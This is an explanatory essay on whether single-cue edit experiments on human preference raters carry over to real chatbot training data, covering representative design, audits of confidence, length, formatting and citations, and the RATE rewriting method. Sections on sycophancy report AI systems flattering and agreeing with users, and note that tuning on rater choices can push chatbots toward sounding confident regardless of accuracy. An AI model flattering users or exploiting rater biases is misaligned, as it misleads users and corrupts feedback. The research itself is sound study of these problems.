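# Ecological validity of single-factor edit experiments on preference raters

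## What is a single-factor audit of preference raters, and what would make it ecologically valid?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay or invite people, called raters, to compare the chatbots' answers, and train later versions on their choices. The companies want raters to pick the better answer, but raters may also respond to features that have little to do with quality, such as how long an answer is, how sure it sounds, or whether it is a bulleted list. A feature that may sway a rater is called a cue. In a single-factor audit, a researcher changes one cue in a response, tries to hold the rest fixed, and measures how much raters' judgments change.

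A single-factor audit can show that a cue causes a shift in raters' preferences, which is hard to establish in other ways. But in ordinary preference data, two responses differ in many respects at once, and the people who judge them may have little in common with the audit's raters. Ecological validity, as most researchers now use the term, is the degree to which a result holds under the materials, people and tasks of the real setting.

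Ordinary collection goes roughly like this. Someone writes a prompt. A language model produces two responses to it (or two models produce one each), and a rater reads both and picks one. After many thousands of rounds the developer has a dataset of prompts, response pairs and choices. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response as input and outputs a single number, and adjusts it until the responses that raters chose tend to get the higher numbers. The usual assumption is that a rater's choice between responses A and B depends only on the gap between their scores:

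$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Finally, the developer tunes the language model to write responses that score highly. Some developers skip the separate reward model and tune on the choices directly. This procedure does not separate good reasons for a choice from bad ones. If raters favour confident answers, those answers score higher, and tuning makes the chatbot sound more confident whether or not it is right.

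### An invented audit from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether raters reward confidence. She collects 200 everyday questions and has a model answer each one. One question is why the lower leaves of a tomato plant have turned yellow, and the model answers: "The plant is probably short of nitrogen. A balanced fertiliser should green up the new growth within about two weeks." She then writes a more confident version: "The plant is short of nitrogen. A balanced fertiliser will green up the new growth within two weeks." The two answers form an edited pair, meaning two versions of one response designed to differ in a single cue.

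Before anyone compares the versions, a separate group of raters scores single responses for confidence from 1 to 5, without knowing which version they are reading. If the confident twins do not score higher than the originals, the edit has failed and the experiment stops. Otherwise, five new raters see each pair in random left-right order and are asked to choose the better response, with no mention of confidence. Suppose raters choose the confident twin in 580 of 1,000 judgments. With no effect, they would choose it about 500 times, so the isolated effect (the effect of the cue on edited pairs) is 8 percentage points.

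The outline comes from a study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They put hidden instructions into a model's input to make its answers more or less assertive. One group of raters scored the answers for quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The invented researcher edits an existing answer, but Hosking et al. had the model write a new one under each instruction.

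The order of the responses was random and the twins differ only in the edit, so something in the edit moved the raters by those 8 points. This is internal validity, which *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) defines as a sound demonstration that one variable causally affects another.

Construct validity is harder to achieve, because the raters may have responded to something that changed along with confidence. The confident tomato answer is two words shorter than the hedged one and makes a stronger claim, which could be false where the hedged claim was true. Hosking and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Raters tended to judge simple answers as less assertive, and the instruction to sound unsure raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the main analysis.

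Suppose confidence alone did move the researcher's raters by 8 points. A developer with 100,000 ordinary comparisons still does not know how confidence affected those. Raters in that dataset rarely compared a confident answer with a hedged version of the same answer. They compared it with a different answer, which might be longer, wrong, or full of headings. A natural pair is two responses that models produced independently and that differ in many ways at once. The question of ecological validity is whether the 8-point effect carries over to natural pairs.

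### Sampling situations as one samples people

Psychologists debated this issue long before chatbots existed. Egon Brunswik's *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956) summarized the classical experiment as a procedure that matches a single-factor audit almost exactly. The experimenter is to vary one factor systematically, hold constant everything else that may matter, measure the change in the response, and then "do likewise with other variables and add up effects."

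Brunswik objected that this method breaks up the relationships variables have outside the laboratory. An experimenter may link variables that normally vary separately. For example, if two lines are the same distance from a viewer, their real lengths vary in proportion to the size of their images on the retina, so nobody can tell which of the two the viewer is judging. The experimenter may also separate variables that normally go together. In a study of how people judge character from photographs, the student soldiers who posed all had to wear the same clothes and take the same posture, which removed any link between how people dress and what they are like. Editing a response also separates variables. If confident answers in real data also tend to be detailed, editing only the confidence breaks that link.

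His alternative, representative design, leaves the variables as they naturally occur. The researcher samples situations from the setting of interest, as a pollster samples voters, then uses statistics to separate the variables' effects. Dhami and colleagues describe his own 1944 attempt. Over four weeks, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of the object she was looking at. This produced a sample of 180 situations.

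In *Representative Design*, Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond (1998) states the principle that researchers may generalise only to the people and circumstances they have sampled. He complains that psychologists apply this principle to people but forget it for everything else. In studies he describes, fifty to several hundred subjects judged a single person, and the psychologists then drew conclusions about how well people judge each other in general.

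Brunswik quantified this complaint in the soldier study, in which 25 judges looked at photographs of 46 men. He calculated one standard error for predicting how new judges would rate the same men and another for predicting how the same judges would rate new men. The tomato researcher needs both as well. If she had shown one edited pair to 1,000 raters, her margin of error would have been only about 3 points, but she would not have known how raters respond to any other question, answer or edit.

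Representative sampling clearly matters in one area of psychology, research on overconfidence. When people answer general-knowledge questions and state how sure they are, they are usually overconfident. Dhami and colleagues review an earlier experiment by Hoffrage and two colleagues, in which participants answering hand-picked questions were right 52.9% of the time and 66.7% confident on average. When the questions compared German cities drawn at random, participants were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident. A later review of 130 datasets by other researchers found the same pattern, with overconfidence close to zero when the questions were representative.

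Evidence is less clear on how much weight people give to each cue, which is closer to what an audit measures. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared these weights under representative and unrepresentative conditions, and six reported differences. In one of the six, livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven features when they rated pigs from artificial paper descriptions, but fewer than three when they rated photographs of pigs. However, there were only eight photographs, and a regression on eight cases could hardly have detected many more features. In another, students who rated cars weighted two features differently in the two conditions, but both sets of weights predicted their ratings of further cars equally well. Given this evidence, an artificial stimulus set is a reason to check a finding, but it doesn't prove that the finding fails.

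Critics have long said that representative design is impossible because nobody can list all the situations in which people judge sizes, or each other, and then sample from the list. Brunswik conceded that his size study had no precisely defined population of situations. Preference data is easier to sample because a developer's log of prompts and response pairs is the population, or close to it, and anyone with access can sample from it at random. Outsiders often have to use public datasets instead.

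A deeper objection is that experimenters need not generalise at all, since they only want to see what happens under the conditions that best test a hypothesis. Hammond regards this as an impasse. The objection seems a fair defence of an audit that tests whether confidence can sway raters, but it does not justify claiming that confidence has swayed the ratings in a particular dataset.

### A term with two meanings

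Brunswik used "ecological validity" differently, to mean the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. His term for whether a result would carry over to new situations was "ecological generality". In his sense, confidence has high ecological validity if confident answers are more often correct, and how strongly raters rely on confidence is a separate quantity.

The newer meaning was in print by 1962, when Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* used the term for generalising from the laboratory to life outside it and credited that sense to Brunswik. Hammond calls the newer meaning a corruption. Kihlstrom (2021) accepts both uses in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020)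 give the most practical advice, which is to name the specific context of interest instead of appealing to "the real world". For an audit, that context is a particular data collection effort, with its own prompts, models, raters and instructions.

Brunswik's older meaning still bears on audits, because people may follow a cue only to the extent that it has been reliable for them. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, had 909 online participants choose among three shapes over 40 rounds, with the payoffs revealed after each choice. For each participant, they varied how often a cue, such as a pre-selected option, pointed to the best choice. In rounds where the cue carried no information about which option was best, participants were 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to follow it for every 10 percentage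 points by which its reliability so far was higher.

Raters do not usually learn whether they chose well, so the effect may be weaker for them. Still, a rater who has spent weeks on pairs where the confident answer was usually better could rely on confidence more than one who has seen only pairs in which one answer is an edited copy of the other.

### Where an audit departs from ordinary collection

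Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as a product of three distributions:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \underbrace{\Pr(p)}_{\text{prompts}} \cdot \underbrace{\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)}_{\text{responses}} \cdot \underbrace{\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)}_{\text{labels}}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two responses, and $y$ is the label, which is 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 if B. A researcher who runs an audit can change the source of the prompts, how models answer them, or the probability that raters choose each response given what they see.

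The auditor always changes the responses. Every pair in her audit matches word for word except for a "probably", and such pairs almost never occur in ordinary data collection. This matters first because a dataset can only reveal a preference for something that varies within its pairs, which Movva and colleagues call a measurable preference. If both responses in every pair sound equally sure, the dataset carries no information about whether raters prefer confidence, however large the effect measured in the audit.

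The size of the effect changes too. Suppose that the scoring rule given earlier holds exactly and that confidence adds a fixed amount to a response's score. If a confident response beats an otherwise equal one 58% of the time, confidence adds 0.32. In a natural pair where the response's other qualities already give it an 88% chance of winning, the same 0.32 raises that chance to 91%, a gain of 3 points instead of 8. A 12% chance rises to about 16%. The natural-mix effect is the effect of a cue averaged over the combinations of other cues found in real responses. In a dataset full of uneven pairs like these, it would be less than half the isolated effect, even though raters value confidence equally throughout. If the value they place on confidence depends on the other cues present, this conversion no longer holds.

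The labels change when the researcher uses a different rater pool (the population from which raters come) or a different task framing (the instructions, response format, incentives and setting under which they judge). Hosking and colleagues recruited native English speakers through Prolific, an online panel, and asked for quality scores from 1 to 5. A developer may use trained contractors or the chatbot's users, and ask only which of two responses is better. Even with the same people and instructions, raters who see near-identical twins may wonder what the researcher is after and judge differently because of it.

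The choice of prompts is easy to overlook. Hosking and colleagues built theirs from news articles to summarise, product descriptions to write and how-to questions, but people ask chatbots for much else. Raters might reward a firm tone in an answer about tomato leaves and penalise it in one about a lump in the neck. This is the easiest departure from real use to fix, since a researcher with access to real prompts can sample them.

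Even with better sampling of prompts and raters, an audit could miss features that a reward model learns. A reward model learns from whatever predicts the raters' choices, and as Movva and colleagues point out, a feature need not cause a choice for a model to learn it. If raters care only about accuracy, and the confident answers in a dataset are usually the accurate ones, then confidence will predict their choices. A reward model trained on those choices may come to score confidence highly, even though an audit of the same raters, with accuracy held fixed, would find that confidence has no effect.

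## What have these audits done, and what did they find?

### Confidence and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues used their hidden instructions to vary both the assertiveness and the complexity of answers. They told models to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" to get unsure answers, and to write as if they knew the topic very well to get assertive ones. Two other instructions asked for short, simple words or for long, technical ones. Five models answered with each instruction and with no instruction, producing 1,500 answers. Raters made 7,200 annotations on these answers, including quality checks.

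The raters who scored overall quality rated unsure answers lowest, and assertive and complex answers slightly higher than ordinary ones. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. But the group that rated assertiveness was asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and good answers tend to be persuasive, so some of that correlation may come from the question's wording.

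A different group looked for errors. For comparison, the researchers labelled 300 of the answers themselves and called these the "expert" labels. After leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

| | Unsure answers | Ordinary answers | Assertive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 7.1% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Researchers | 12.5% | 20.3% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were the most accurate of the three by the raters' judgments but the least accurate by the researchers'. Complexity had no such effect. Raters found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

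Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues included responses that belonged to a different prompt, and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time. Raters also had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. However, they earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Few raters can have looked much up in that time, since they had to check two answers for seven kinds of error.

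The researchers' own figures are less reliable, because the samples were small and the researchers knew what they were hoping to find. Their 300 labels covered five styles, or about 60 answers each, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly 6 and 14 answers.

The instructions also changed more than tone. Even with the extra refusals left out, the unsure-sounding answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters' impressions of assertiveness and complexity overlapped, so neither effect can be attributed entirely to one cue.

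*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the confidence expressed in a model's explanation of its answer, using phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". People's confidence in the answer rose with each increase in the model's stated confidence, for every model and question type tested. Relying on stated confidence is sensible if the model is more often right when it sounds sure, but in the data from Hosking and colleagues, where an instruction determined the tone, the answers that sounded sure were more often wrong.

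### Planted errors and shortened answers

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers, so they knew in advance which were wrong. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. An answer could be correct, contain minor or major factual errors, or read as if an English learner had written it, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers reviewed every answer by hand and edited those in which GPT-4 had not made the requested mistakes. The major errors were obvious, such as an answer about coping with stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

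On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 377 American crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs. After a 20-second wait, they could pick a winner or declare a tie. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200 pairs under the same instructions. Each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they were not experts in the subjects of the questions.

The results take the form of Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. A lead of $d$ points means that an answer should win this share of its comparisons, counting a tie as half a win:

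$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Converted in this way, the ratings give the following expected scores for the first answer in each pair:

| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (100 words) against several major errors (100 words) | 59% | 83% |
| Correct (100 words) against correct (50 words) | 67% | 68% |
| Correct (50 words) against several major errors (100 words) | 42% | 69% |

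The crowdworkers preferred a long answer full of major errors to a correct one half as long. The experts did not, although they cared about length just as much.

The crowdworkers may have noticed the errors and not minded, or they may have missed them. Wu and Aji also ran a version in which raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which helps to distinguish these explanations. On accuracy alone, crowdworkers rated the short correct answers 963 and the short answers with major errors 955, which is nearly the same, so most of them probably missed the errors. Length affected the crowdworkers' ratings as strongly as the experts', so random clicking is an unlikely explanation for the similar accuracy ratings, because it would have weakened the effect of length too.

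The preference for long answers is less clearly a bias. A 50-word answer usually contains less information than a 100-word one, and a reader may reasonably want more. GPT-4 also wrote each version from scratch, so two versions could recommend different things. The experiment gives good evidence that crowdworkers overlook factual errors, but it cannot show whether they prefer length itself or the detail that comes with it.

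### Formatting, padding and appeals to authority

Some recent audits keep the content of a response closer to constant. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared 30 pairs in which one response was plain prose and the other had the same content with headings, bullets and bold type. They chose the formatted version in 57% of their verdicts, and agreed with each other on barely more than half of the pairs. With only 60 verdicts, even if all were independent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 69%. That range includes both no preference and a preference as strong as the crowdworkers' preference for longer answers.

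*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) has more data, from three computer science graduate students who compared original answers with edited ones, rating 250 pairs for each of several cues. Some edits rewrote the answer to make it wordier or change its emotional tone. Others left the body of the answer untouched and added a cue such as an appeal to authority or popularity. The students scored each pair for factual consistency, logical coherence, completeness and overall quality, on a scale from 1 (the edited answer was much worse) through 3 (the two were equivalent) to 5 (the edited answer was much better).

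For authority, the four average scores ranged from 2.96 to 3.04. For wordiness, the averages were 3.01 for factual consistency and 2.96 for completeness. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which is more demanding than failing to find a difference. For these cues, it ruled out an average more than 0.30 away from 3.

This result may not mean that the cues have no effect on people, because the researchers were studying bias in AI judges and only needed to confirm that their edits left the quality of an answer unchanged. Graduate students who score near-identical texts on four separate scales are likely to notice that the texts say the same thing. A crowdworker who picks a favourite might still prefer the one with an impressive reference. An average of 3 could also hide a cue that helped some answers and hurt others. The scale refers to "the edited answer", so if the students saw that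 wording, they knew which answer the researchers had changed.

The evidence on length is therefore mixed. Padding did not impress the graduate students, but in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The results may differ because these participants were judging whether an answer was correct, with no shorter version beside it to show that the extra words added little. No experiment here tests that explanation directly.

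Researchers run similar audits on AI judges. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 12 types of bias.

### Agreement with the user

Some of the larger recent experiments concern sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison first under tight control and then in conditions closer to ordinary use.

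In the controlled version, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined themselves as the person describing it. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that this person was in the wrong. Each participant then read one AI reply, which either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the vote. In the second version, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made the chatbot either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic one endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

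Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher in both versions, but other effects were smaller in the live chats. On a 7-point scale, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.04 points in the controlled version and 1.04 in the live one. It lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45 points and 0.49 points, respectively. So the effect on ratings, which a developer would collect as feedback, was the same size in artificial and realistic conditions, while the effects on beliefs and intentions fell by about half and two-thirds. The two versions differ in too many ways to say what caused the drop. For example, people may hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's.

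The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Participants may have rated them highly for the flattery or for leaving out something unwelcome.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used hidden instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini three personas: an objective one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. A baseline version had no persona. Each participant used one of the four versions. In one group, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

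The personas did behave differently. On questions where the user states an opinion, the objective persona agreed 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 89.5%. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer on factual questions, the personas' accuracy was 81.9%, 59.6% and 8.7%, in the same order.

Participants found the objective persona, which agreed with them less than the baseline did, less respectful and less satisfying than the other three personas, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The two sycophantic personas agreed more than the baseline, but Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between either of them and the baseline on these measures.

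This fits the earlier result from Cheng and colleagues, who compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial ones with a less sycophantic one. That difference resembles the one between the baseline and the objective persona. Their finding does not imply that more flattery than usual would raise ratings further. But Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per persona in each study, so they could have missed a modest effect. People may also have rated the objective persona lower because of its manner, even though it was instructed to stay respectful.

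Both teams' participants rated conversations in which they had a personal stake. Raters who judge replies to other people's prompts may care less about agreement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) asked people to compare edited pairs, and they chose the sycophantic version only about half the time.

### Citations, explanations and the choice of questions

The effect of adding citations also depends on how many an answer already has. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but they trusted answers with five no more than answers with one. An audit would therefore find an effect if it added a citation to an answer that had none, but might not if the answer already had one. People also trusted answers less when the citations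 were random.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible answers to multiple-choice questions were, with or without an accompanying argument. Correct answers received lower average ratings when they came with an argument in their favour. This is a guess, but defending something obvious may make readers wonder why it needs defending.

Explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. Participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) had a stake in judging an AI's answers correctly, but they still accepted more answers when they saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Those who saw the full reasoning accepted 64.5% of the answers, and 41.9% of the accepted answers were wrong. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when explanations gave points both for and against an answer.

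The choice of questions can produce a result by itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI's answer with no explanation or sources agreed with it 67.2% of the time when it was correct and 78.2% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked right. They attributed the result to their materials and advised against generalising from it. Hand-picked general-knowledge questions had inflated psychologists' estimates of overconfidence in much the same way.

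### How the designs compare

Raters who realise what a researcher has changed may judge differently, so it matters whether a study checked for this. Hosking and colleagues reported no such check, and Wu and Aji describe none in their main text. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), participants talked to an AI that used standard English and to one that used either African American English or queer slang, and after each conversation they answered a question about how the AI sounded. But this question was meant to confirm that the cue had registered, so participants passed only if they noticed the dialect.

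Other researchers took precautions that make an edit harder to spot, such as shuffling the order of responses or showing each person a single version, but these do not show whether anyone spotted it. The last column of the table gives each study's check for this or, if there was none, any relevant details of the design.

| Audit | How the versions came about | Cues | Raters | Task | Was the edit unnoticed? |
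|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Models wrote new answers under hidden instructions | Assertiveness, complexity | Native English speakers on Prolific | Score quality from 1 to 5; other groups marked errors or rated style | No check reported |
| Wu and Aji | GPT-4 wrote every version; researchers edited by hand | Factual errors, length, language errors | 377 US crowdworkers, 20 people with master's degrees | Pick the better answer or a tie | No check in the main text |
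| Bharadwaj and colleagues | A model rewrote a response to add the cue, then rewrote it again to make the comparison version | Length, lists, jargon, sycophancy, vagueness | Three judgments per pair | Choose between the two versions | No check in the method section |
| Cheng and colleagues | Contrasting replies, then live chats with a modified model | Sycophancy | 804 and 800 participants | Rate quality and trust | Each person saw one version |
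| *Judging the Judges* | Same content with and without formatting | Headings, bullets, bold type | Two annotators | Choose between the two versions | Random order, to hide the pattern |
| *Inside the Unfair Judge* | Rewritten answers, or unchanged answers with an added cue | Wordiness, emotional tone, authority, popularity and others | Three computer science graduate students | Compare edited and original answers on four scales | The scale refers to the edited answer |
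| Naveed and Fain | Live chats with one model under different hidden instructions | Degree of sycophancy | 200 and 198 people on Prolific | Rate respect, trust and satisfaction | Each person met one persona |

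## Does an edit change only the cue it is meant to change?

An edit rarely changes only the intended cue, because changing how confident an answer sounds requires changing its words. The researcher with the tomato answer could make it sound more confident in several ways. If she deletes "probably", the answer gets shorter and its claim gets stronger. If she adds "I am certain that", the answer gets longer and gains a first-person speaker. If she adds "as any gardener knows", the answer appeals to popular opinion. All three versions are more confident than the original, but each contains at least one off-target change, meaning a change to something other than the intended cue.

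Off-target changes can be large, like the extra refusals in the study by Hosking and colleagues. In the sample pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues give for their length cue, the short answer lists three benefits of regular exercise. The long one adds that the exercise should be aerobic and last 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol levels, and says only that people "may experience" the benefits. It is also more technical, more specific and less confident, so a rater who rejects it may be objecting to something other than its length.

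Random assignment does not solve this problem. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that researchers can usually randomise only which text a person reads, not the features inside it. *VoirDire* (2026), which concerns AI judges, divides the difference between two judgments of an edited pair into four parts. In the tomato edit, these would be the intended change (the more confident tone), accidental changes to the quality being judged (the stronger and possibly false claim), other unintended changes (the two missing words), and noise (the raters' inconsistency). More raters will average out the noise but not the unintended changes.

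### One treatment, many versions

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with medical treatments. In a trial of surgery, patients may have different surgeons, and some surgeons are better than others. "The effect of surgery" then has no single value for a given patient. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss the assumption that would remove the difficulty, which VanderWeele had earlier named treatment variation irrelevance. It holds that all versions of a treatment have the same effect on a given person. Formally, let $Y_j(a, k)$ be the outcome for person $j$ if treatment is set to $a$ by means of version $k$. Then

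$$Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k') \quad \text{for all } j, \text{ all } a, \text{ and all versions } k, k' \text{ of } a$$

In an audit, $j$ is a rater, $a$ is the level of the cue, and $k$ is the wording that produces it. Under this assumption, a rater would give the same judgment whether the researcher deleted "probably" or added "as any gardener knows". The assumption can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, the choice of wording might not affect how many factual errors raters find, but might change how much they like the answer.

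Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, apply this idea to edited text. They call every such edit a compound treatment because it bundles the variable of interest with the words used to express it. They take three possible remedies from the epidemiologists. A researcher can define the treatment more narrowly until its versions no longer differ in effect, try many wordings and show that the effect is stable, or accept an average over the versions and work out when that average is meaningful.

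Under a narrow definition, a study of deleting "probably" tells us less about confidence in general, so an average over different wordings is often more useful. VanderWeele and Hernan describe a patient who must decide about surgery but cannot choose the surgeon, and who therefore needs the average effect over the surgeons who might operate. Similarly, a developer needs the average over the wordings that its own models use. If an auditor always deletes hedges, but the developer's models sound confident by writing "definitely", the audit's average could be correct for its own edits but wrong for the developer's dataset.

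Some of the changes that accompany an edited cue also accompany it in natural text. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which tends to come with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism in real texts includes part of the effect of positive emotion. The paper aims to estimate that combined effect, which is reasonable if a developer wants to know what happens when responses become more optimistic in the usual way. But an editing model's side effects need not match the features that naturally accompany a cue, so a messy edit can't replace natural data.

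### Rewriting twice

Researchers now often have a language model do the editing, which adds the model's own habits to every edited text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) cancel some of these habits by rewriting each response twice, a method they developed for reward models.

Suppose we want to measure how much confidence affects a reward model's scores, using responses labelled confident or hedged. The simplest method, which Reber and colleagues call naive, subtracts the average score of the hedged responses from that of the confident ones. The result also includes the effects of every other difference between the two groups. The next method uses a language model to rewrite each response to the opposite level of confidence, with instructions to change nothing else, and compares each response with its rewrite. The topic and most of the content now match, but only one of the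 two texts has been rewritten. RATE therefore has the language model rewrite that text again, back to the original level of confidence, and compares the two rewrites.

A toy example shows the difference. Say that a reward model gives every response 5 points, adds 0.3 if it is confident, and subtracts 1 if it contains typos. Half of our responses are confident, and 10% of those have typos. The other half are hedged, and 50% of those have typos. The rewriter always fixes typos, whatever we ask it to do. The true effect of confidence is 0.3, but the methods give these results:

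| Method | Confident originals | Hedged originals | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Average score 5.2 | Average score 4.5 | 0.7 |
| One rewrite | 5.2 − 5.0 = 0.2 | 5.3 − 4.5 = 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Two rewrites (RATE) | 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3 | 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

When each response is rewritten only once, fixing typos makes confidence look worse among the originally confident responses and better among the originally hedged ones. These errors would cancel if typos were equally common in both groups. But many audits edit in only one direction, and an auditor who only made hedged responses confident would report 0.8.

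Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much a reward model valued beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. When GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to change the opening letter, it also corrected the typos without being asked. One misspelled review scored −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both scored −5.6. As the researchers misspelled more words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while the estimate from RATE, which compares the two rewrites, stayed close to it. The second rewrite is not always so important. When they tested whether length affects a sentiment classifier, a single rewrite gave an estimate near zero, although it drifted a little as length and sentiment became more correlated.

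For real reward models, naive estimates of how much length raises the scores were much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

### The two assumptions behind RATE

RATE comes with a proof that rests on two assumptions. Let $w$ be the cue, $z$ the features that the rewriter never touches, such as the topic, and $\xi$ the features that it may alter, such as spelling. The rewriter's errors must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that $\xi$ comes from the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding confidence or removing it. And the reward must be additive:

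$$R(x, y) = R_{W,Z}(x, w, z) + R_{\xi}(x, \xi)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. Under these assumptions, the expected difference between the confident and the hedged rewrite is

$$\big(R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big) - \big(R_{W,Z}(x,0,z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big) = R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,z)$$

The error terms cancel and leave the effect of the cue. The theorem shows that, for a random sample of responses and a bounded reward, RATE's estimates are correct on average and their typical error halves each time the sample size quadruples. Reber and colleagues describe the assumptions as sufficient conditions and say the theorem is meant to show that the method can work in at least some situations.

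The assumption about direction fails if the rewriter adds something only when it adds the cue. In the toy example, suppose the rewriter also adds a concrete detail worth 0.2 whenever it makes a response confident, and removes one whenever it adds hedges. RATE's estimate of the effect would then be 0.5. The extra detail in the long exercise answer is a change of this kind, and rewriting both sides does not remove it.

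Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings, and used another model to judge whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than its source. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of paraphrases changed the certainty. These errors depended on the starting text. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain sources but lowered it for only 20–50% of the most certain ones.

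RATE also requires the second rewrite to make the same kinds of errors as the first. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases, the certainty of scientific findings shifted mostly in the first round and then levelled off, which is roughly what RATE requires. But in sentences from radiology reports, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of these sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five.

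These figures are less exact than they look because people, including the 129 who checked the judging model's verdicts, disagree a lot about which of two sentences is more certain. However, the model agreed with their consensus better than the average person did. The task was also plain paraphrasing, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewrites meant to change a cue.

### What happens when the raters are human

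Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to make 100 pairs per cue for their human audit. This keeps any polish that the rewriter adds to both texts from biasing the comparison, but raters never judged a response as the model first wrote it.

An example from Reber and colleagues shows how much a rewritten text can differ from its original. A forum answer about video games, written casually and mostly in lower case, scored 0.117 with a reward model. GPT-4o rewrote it as a longer answer in tidy standard prose, which scored 0.155, and then shortened that version, which stayed tidy and scored 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer version suggests that the added length raised the score by 0.038, whereas RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0.007. If the last version is about as short as the original, most of the apparent gain came from the rewriting. RATE gives the better estimate of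 the effect of length, but its estimate is for tidy prose.

That would not matter if the additivity assumption held, because it rules out any interaction between the cue and the rewriting errors, so a cue would be worth the same in tidy and untidy text. The assumption fails if, for example, readers like confidence in clean responses but give no credit for it in responses with typos. In the toy example, confidence would then be worth 0.3 in the 70% of originals without typos and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.21. RATE would still report 0.3, because the rewriter has removed all the typos. Human ratings on a fixed scale can also break additivity, because a polished response may already score near the top and have little room to rise.

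How much this matters probably depends on the material. Many of the texts in Reber and colleagues' tests were forum posts and film reviews written by people. Responses in preference data come from models, so they may already read much like a rewriter's output, especially if the same model wrote and rewrote them. An auditor can check this by comparing the original responses with the twice-rewritten versions.

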